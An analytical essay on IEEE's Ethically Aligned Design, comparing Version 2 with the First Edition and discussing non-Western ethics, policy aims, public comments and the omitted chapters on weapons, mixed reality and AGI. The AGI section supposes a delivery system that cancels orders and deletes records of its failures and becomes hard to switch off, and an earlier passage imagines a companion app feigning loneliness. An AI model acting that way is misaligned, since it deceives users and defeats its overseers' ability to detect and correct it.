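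The rule about who benefits also leaves out the company that made the machine. The committee contrasts the benefit of the person with the benefit of "the agent itself", meaning the machine, but the more realistic worry is that deception benefits the company. A companion app might pretend to be lonely so that its user will renew a subscription, though the app itself gains nothing.

### Does the ethics chapter answer the charge of Western bias?

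The chapter *Classical Ethics in A/IS* most directly addresses the complaint that Version 1 was too Western. One of its issues is "The monopoly on ethics by Western ethical traditions", and three more apply Buddhist, Ubuntu and Shinto ideas to design.

Ubuntu is a philosophical tradition from sub-Saharan Africa based on the idea that a person is a person through other people. According to the committee, its fundamental question about A/IS is how a system affects the community where it is used. Suppose a village clinic wants to replace its weekly health class with a chatbot that people can use at home. A designer who starts with the individual will ask whether the advice is accurate, whether each patient consents and whether the data is secure, and the chatbot might pass all three tests.

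A designer who starts with Ubuntu will also ask what happens to the people who used to meet at the weekly class, and to the health worker who taught it. The committee counts lost jobs and skills as harm to the community, and easier access and support as benefits. The better design might therefore be a chatbot that answers simple questions and encourages people to come to the class.

Other ethical theories can reach the same answer. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on overall happiness, would count the loss of company as a harm. But the Ubuntu designer asks about the community from the start, when the plan is still easy to change. The committee does not discuss a danger in this approach. A woman who wants private advice on contraception may need protection from her community, and an ethic that treats social harmony as the greatest good may not provide it.

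The affective computing committee feared that AI would strengthen group identity at the expense of individual autonomy, and it recommended education to "encourage individuation". The ethics committee wanted to counterbalance this kind of individualist ideal, and Version 2 does not reconcile the two positions.

In Inverse's *Ethical Robots Will Use 3,000-Year-Old Teachings to Perfect the A.I. Future*, Havens said that Western ethics since Aristotle has put the individual first, while Confucianism, Shinto and Ubuntu put the community first. The ethics committee gives a more careful history, in which Plato and Aristotle linked the individual to the family and the city, and modern thinkers, especially Kant, separated the individual from both.

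The chapter has had some success in widening the discussion. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute listed the Buddhist, Ubuntu and Shinto material among the chapter's three notable features, and *Learning from Indigenous Cultures* builds on that material to include indigenous traditions.

The chapter on ethical traditions is only a partly convincing answer to the charge of bias, though, because most of its practical guidance still relies on Western theories. The committee recommends that anyone defining autonomy first consider free will and liberty from John Stuart Mill's perspective, and it describes its proposed method for teaching engineers as "basically Kantian and Millian ethics in play". On Ubuntu, it mainly recommends more research, and adds the sensible but general advice to work closely with users. Confucianism appears in the introduction but has no issue of its own.

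The treatment of Buddhism is the weakest part of the chapter. The committee writes that Western philosophical ethics uses scientific methods, and that Buddhism simply assumes liberation from suffering is good and so belongs with customs and worldviews. The committee overlooks centuries of argument among Buddhist philosophers and ranks Western ethics above Buddhism, the kind of ranking the chapter was supposed to correct.

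The committee also quotes the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, who raises a deeper problem for an organisation that writes standards. Wong argues that standards carry values and can make local approaches look illegitimate when they conflict with liberal democratic values. The committee replies that liberal values were meant to accommodate differences, but concedes that Western values dominate in practice. It recommends returning to the foundations of responsible innovation and including non-liberal perspectives. It does not explain what an engineer should do if those perspectives conflict with human rights, which IEEE lists as its first principle.

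In the First Edition, the chapter grew from 24 pages to 32, and IEEE added the School of Mo, an ancient Chinese tradition, to the examples in its introduction. But the same introduction gives the ultimate goal of A/IS as *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's term for flourishing.

### Advice to governments

The policy chapter is written for governments, and IEEE summarises it as five aims. The First Edition also has five aims but changes some of their content.

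| Version 2 | First Edition |
|---|---|
| Support internationally recognised legal norms | The same |
| Develop a workforce with expertise in A/IS | Develop expertise within government |
| Seek leadership in research and development | Make governance and ethics core parts of research, development, purchasing and use |
| Regulate for public safety and responsibility | Regulate for public safety and responsible system design |
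| Educate the public about the effects on society | The same |

The most important change concerns research and development. Leadership in research was an odd aim for international ethical recommendations, because countries compete for it and most cannot have it. Any government can pursue the new aim, and the reference to purchasing gives governments some means of enforcing it. For example, a government that buys scheduling software for its hospitals can refuse any product that has not had a well-being assessment, without passing a new law.

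The new aim of developing expertise within government is also sensible, since regulators need to understand the systems they regulate. But a country still needs trained engineers outside government, and this aim no longer mentions them.

Vlad had asked that policy also cover physical security, health and environmental protection, but IEEE's 2019 summary of the chapter still lists only human rights, safety, privacy, cybersecurity and public understanding.

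## From public comment to the First Edition, and the chapters left out

IEEE received more than 300 pages of comments on Version 2, about 50% more than on Version 1. Ten of the thirteen chapters carried over to the First Edition. The chapters on autonomous weapons, AGI and mixed reality did not, and IEEE does not appear to have published them as part of Ethically Aligned Design since.

### Who commented on Version 2

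IEEE published the comments in a single file, changing only the fonts and spacing. The file has 73 entries but fewer independent views. Sixteen entries (22%) came from groups of engineering students at the University of Virginia, 78 students in all. Some groups say they are in their fourth year, so the comments were probably a class assignment. Three people also appear twice.

The remaining entries are more varied and include the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, and the chipmaker Intel. A member of Ontario's Ministry of the Attorney General and an adviser on AI policy to the Slovak government also wrote in. So did specialists in two of the subjects that IEEE later left out. Reyes Jiménez-Segovia was researching the law on autonomous weapons, and Randall Parker was from a project called Open Simulated General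 Intelligence.

The comments were hardly more global than the first draft. Judging by stated affiliations, two entries came from India (both from the same person) and one each from Brazil, Israel and Russia. None came from China, Japan, Korea or any African country, although several people gave no location. IEEE's new members from Asia could still influence the text through their committees, so the comments alone do not show how Western the final version would be.

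The commenters disagreed about oversight. Rivoire doubted that appointing a Chief Values Officer would help, arguing that companies already have too many chefs and not enough cooks. Rivoire also opposed adding more watchdogs and wanted IEEE to give every employee the means to raise ethical questions. Nippoldt, by contrast, wanted third parties to check companies' work. The two proposals can work together, but companies that ignore their employees especially need outside checks.

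Vlad had a more basic doubt about the Methodologies chapter. The committee had complained of poor documentation, and Vlad replied that most complex systems have this problem because managers are short of time and money and customers reward speed. Vlad suggested using law and economics to make companies pay for the accidents they cause. This is one of the better suggestions in the collection, because it would give managers a reason to delay a release. Advice to document a system carefully does little for an engineer whose manager is rushing to release it.

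Dent-Spargo (2018) wrote in *Ethical Robot Design v.2* that the draft was still open to comments on 26 March, two weeks after the original deadline, which suggests that IEEE had already extended the deadline.

Some readers may not have realised that Version 2 was a draft. Explore AI Ethics' *IEEE* (2017) describes it as containing more than a hundred recommendations for people "to utilize right away", although every one of them is labelled "candidate".

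### The plan for the final text

In its summary of Version 2, IEEE explained how it would turn the draft into a final text. An organising committee, with members from every chapter committee and every P7000 working group, would set criteria for voting on the candidate recommendations. Voting would follow the IEEE Standards Association's consensus rules. IEEE would then publish a handbook, "very likely" arranged by theme or principle instead of by committee.

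It carried out this plan only in part.

| Planned in Version 2 | Published in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Votes on each candidate recommendation | "Recommendations", without the word "candidate"; the introduction gives no vote totals |
| Arrangement by theme or principle | Arrangement by committee, with a new opening chapter that links the principles to the other chapters |
| Recommendations on all existing issues | No chapters on weapons, AGI or mixed reality |
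| A glossary to unify the terms | A glossary project listed separately |
| A "final version" | A "First Edition" |

IEEE says the First Edition distils "the consensus of its vast community of creators". This is a much stronger claim than it made for Version 2, which warned that committee members might not agree with the content. But without vote totals, readers cannot tell how much support any one recommendation had. IEEE also kept a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily its official policy.

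The arrangement by theme would have helped readers most. Someone designing a care robot needs the advice on secure records from the General Principles chapter, on emotional attachment from the Affective Computing chapter and on liability from the Law chapter. A chapter on accountability, for example, could have brought much of this together. The new opening chapter, "From Principles to Practice", is a compromise. It groups the eight principles under three "pillars" (universal human values, political self-determination and data agency, and technical dependability) and shows which chapters deal with each principle. This helps the designer find the relevant chapters, but the advice is still spread across them.

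The switch from "final version" to "First Edition" was sensible, since three chapters were missing and the technology was changing quickly. It also left room for a second edition.

### The chapters that IEEE kept

Six of the eight original chapters survived into 2019. They all grew, though very unevenly.

| Title in Version 2 | Title in the First Edition | Pages in Version 1 | Pages in the First Edition |
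|---|---|---|---|
| General Principles | The same | 7 | 19 |
| Embedding Values into Autonomous Intelligent Systems | Embedding Values into Autonomous and Intelligent Systems | 14 | 29 |
| Methodologies to Guide Ethical Research and Design | Methods to Guide Ethical Research and Design | 13 | 16 |
| Personal Data and Individual Access Control | Personal Data and Individual Agency | 12 | 14 |
| Economics/Humanitarian Issues | A/IS for Sustainable Development | 9 | 29 |
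| Law | The same | 6 | 71 |

The Law chapter was the shortest in Version 1 but makes up about a quarter of the First Edition. IEEE's summaries of the chapter also became more confident. In Version 2, IEEE introduced its points on legal responsibility as examples of frameworks "to consider", but in 2019 it introduced a longer list with the words "It is clear that".

One addition is not clear at all. IEEE writes that the law should generally protect the "manifestations" that A/IS generate, presumably meaning texts, images and other output. Lawyers disagree about whether such output deserves protection when no person created it.

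The economics chapter has a new title that reflects its wider subject. In Version 1, the committee dealt mainly with jobs, retraining, innovation and unequal access to technology. IEEE's 2019 summary ties the chapter to the Sustainable Development Goals, which the United Nations adopted in 2015, and adds the well-being of the environment to that of individuals and society. Much of the rest of the summary repeats Version 2 almost word for word, including the hopeful claim that affordable internet access can bring the benefits of A/IS to people anywhere. Access is necessary, but a farmer with a cheap connection gains little from crop software that does not work in the local language.

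The change from "access control" to "agency" reflects a different idea of how people should manage their data. Version 2 stressed informed consent, which usually means a company writes the terms and a person accepts or refuses them. The First Edition says people should help create the terms and limit the exchange of data to a specific purpose and period. It also says they have a right to benefit from the data. This is a better goal, because few people read the terms they accept, but it depends on companies agreeing to negotiate.

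### Why three chapters are missing

The three omitted chapters took up 51 pages of Version 2. IEEE had grouped them with affective computing under the heading "Future Technology Concerns" in the summary of that draft. The First Edition does not have that heading and places affective computing under "Implementation".

IEEE said in the acknowledgements that it could not include the chapters "for timing reasons". Once they had completed their review and IEEE had accepted them, they could appear in either Ethically Aligned Design or other IEEE publications. IEEE thanked the committees' leaders by name, described their work as ongoing, and gave no indication there that it had rejected their conclusions.

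The note does not explain why these reviews took longer than the others. The weapons and AGI committees had been working since 2016, longer than the policy and well-being committees, whose chapters were ready in time.

### Autonomous weapons

Broadly, an autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a further human command. IEEE's summary of the Version 2 chapter on these weapons lists seven demands. The first is "meaningful human control". The others are audit trails, systems that can explain their decisions to operators, trained and clearly identifiable operators, predictable behaviour, creators who understand the implications of their work, and professional codes that cover systems intended to cause harm.

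Suppose an army buys a drone that circles over a town, looks for enemy radar vehicles and attacks them by itself. Predictable behaviour means the operator knows in advance whether the drone might mistake a television van for a radar vehicle. If the drone learned to recognise its targets from examples, it should be able to show the operator what it has identified and why. An audit trail would preserve that information for an inquiry, and a named operator would have to answer for the attack.

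Meaningful control is harder to define. An officer who has three seconds to approve each attack and sees only the label "radar, 94%" is formally in control but cannot judge whether the label is right. IEEE's summary sets no minimum for time or information, so an army could claim to meet the demand while giving officers very little of either.

Control also depends on the radio link to the drone, which the enemy may jam. In a comment on the chapter about embedding values, Vlad pointed out, though not about weapons, that shutting down is not always safe, because some systems, such as those that fly aircraft, have to keep working in a backup mode. A drone that shut down over the town would fall on it, so a drone that loses the link should hold its fire and fly home.

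Version 2 expanded the chapter from 12 pages to 18. IEEE's summary of Version 1 had mentioned only four of the seven demands, leaving out explanation, identifiable operators and predictability. Adding these three makes the summary more useful to engineers, since they concern how a weapon works and who uses it. But the committee had already listed unpredictable behaviour and weak accountability among its eleven issues in 2016.

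IEEE also weakened its claim about audit trails, changing "guaranteeing accountability" in 2016 to "help guarantee" in 2017. The second wording is right, because a log can show that a drone fired at a van without establishing whether the officer, the army or the manufacturer is to blame.

The list does not include a ban, which is awkward because the committee had warned in Version 1 that legitimising the development of autonomous weapons would set dangerous precedents. Advice on how to build a more accountable weapon may make such weapons look legitimate. The best reply, though it will not reassure people who want a ban, is that some states will build them anyway, and that a weapon with an operator and a log is better than one without them.

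One related recommendation survived in the First Edition. In its legal section, IEEE still asks governments and industry to identify decisions they should never delegate to A/IS. The decision to kill is an obvious example, but IEEE does not mention it there.

IEEE has since published on the subject elsewhere. An independent group under the IEEE Standards Association produced *Ethical and technical challenges in the development, use, and governance of autonomous weapons systems* in 2021. A later research group wrote *A Framework for Human Decision-Making*, a white paper on A/IS in defence. The reseller mystandards.biz (2024) dates it to 4 October 2024.

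The 2024 framework is meant to help people identify the technical points that matter for meeting legal requirements and determine who is responsible at each stage of a system's life. This usefully extends the earlier demand for identifiable operators. If the drone hits a television van because its training images included no such vans, the people who chose the images may be more to blame than the officer on duty.

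The group behind the framework presents it as building on both the 2021 paper and Ethically Aligned Design. IEEE dates the latter to 2019 but links to Version 2. The link may be a mistake, but Version 2 is the more useful reference because the 2019 text has no chapter on weapons. A standard may be some way off, since IEEE listed no active standards or projects from the group in November 2024.

### Mixed reality

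Mixed reality blends the physical world with a digital one, for example through glasses that display labels on the objects in front of the wearer. The 23-page chapter on it was the longest of the three that IEEE left out.

The committee's main concern was identity. According to IEEE's summary, as mixed reality becomes common in work, education, social life and shopping, it could change how people think of themselves and of reality. Software can personalise what each user sees in real time, which raises the question of who controls how a person appears to others.

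Suppose a shop gives its assistants glasses that show each customer's name, past purchases and likely income. An assistant might then treat two customers differently before either has spoken. The customers have no glasses, so they cannot see or correct this information. An ordinary customer database raises similar problems, but the glasses show the record while the assistant is looking at the customer, when it can do the most harm.

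The committee expected the technology to move from headsets to subtler enhancements of the senses. This would make consent harder, because a customer who could see a headset and ask what it is for may not notice a contact lens.

The same equipment could be useful. IEEE Transmitter (2018) describes a virtual doctor who could use data from a patient's wearable sensors to help decide whether the patient needs to go to hospital. In the same article, Jay Iorio, who co-chaired the committee, predicted that by the mid-2020s people would be using mixed reality for things nobody could yet imagine. He named no specific uses, so it is difficult to say whether the prediction came true.

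This subject has the clearest later history of the three. IEEE had renamed the committee Extended Reality by 2019, and a separate IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Extended Reality later published its own reports, including one on education in December 2021 (IEEE, 2021). That report was meant to start a discussion among experts and prepare for technical standards. These reports fit IEEE's statement that the omitted material might appear in other publications, although the one on education covers only one of the settings that concerned the original committee.

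### AGI and superintelligence

The committee on AGI and ASI dealt with systems that do not yet exist in the form it had in mind. In Version 1, it argued that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as a system gets better at pursuing complex goals, acts more independently and works in more areas.

Suppose a retailer tells a system to minimise failed deliveries. A simple system might buy more stock. A more capable one might cancel orders it expects to miss, and one with access to the company's records might delete the evidence of failure. The goal is the same, but the harm grows with the system's ability to pursue it.

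The committee also warned in 2016 that adding safety to a capable system later might be difficult. By the time the retailer discovers the deleted records, it may have dismissed the staff who used to handle orders and connected the system to its suppliers, so switching the system off would stop the business.

Version 2 lengthened the chapter from seven pages to ten, and IEEE's summary of it became gloomier. In the 2016 summary, IEEE wrote that advanced AI might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had, and could bring unprecedented prosperity. The 2017 summary omitted any mention of prosperity and focused on the risks of misuse and poor design.

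It is also more sceptical. IEEE refers to "alleged" AGI and ASI, though not in the chapter's title, and attributes the warning about increasingly dangerous behaviour to "some theories". IEEE seems less sure than before that such systems are possible, but more worried about what they would do.

According to the IEEE summary, "not all AGI-level architectures" (basic system designs) are likely to be capable of alignment with human interests. This is a modest claim, since many designs could still be safe and it would be surprising if every possible design were.

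Developers need to be able to tell the safe designs from the unsafe ones in time. IEEE recommends taking care to determine how different architectures will perform as they become more capable. This is difficult because a test on a weak system may not reveal much about a strong one. The retailer's first system passes any test of whether it deletes records, because it has no access to them, so the design may look safe until someone grants that access. Developers can reduce this risk by testing repeatedly as they add abilities, but they need to be willing to abandon a design they have already invested heavily in.

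IEEE's later work has moved towards systems that people already use. In describing the Global Initiative 2.0, the successor to the programme that wrote Ethically Aligned Design, IEEE cites the spread of large language models and generative AI. It argues for stringent standards to protect public safety and scientific integrity.
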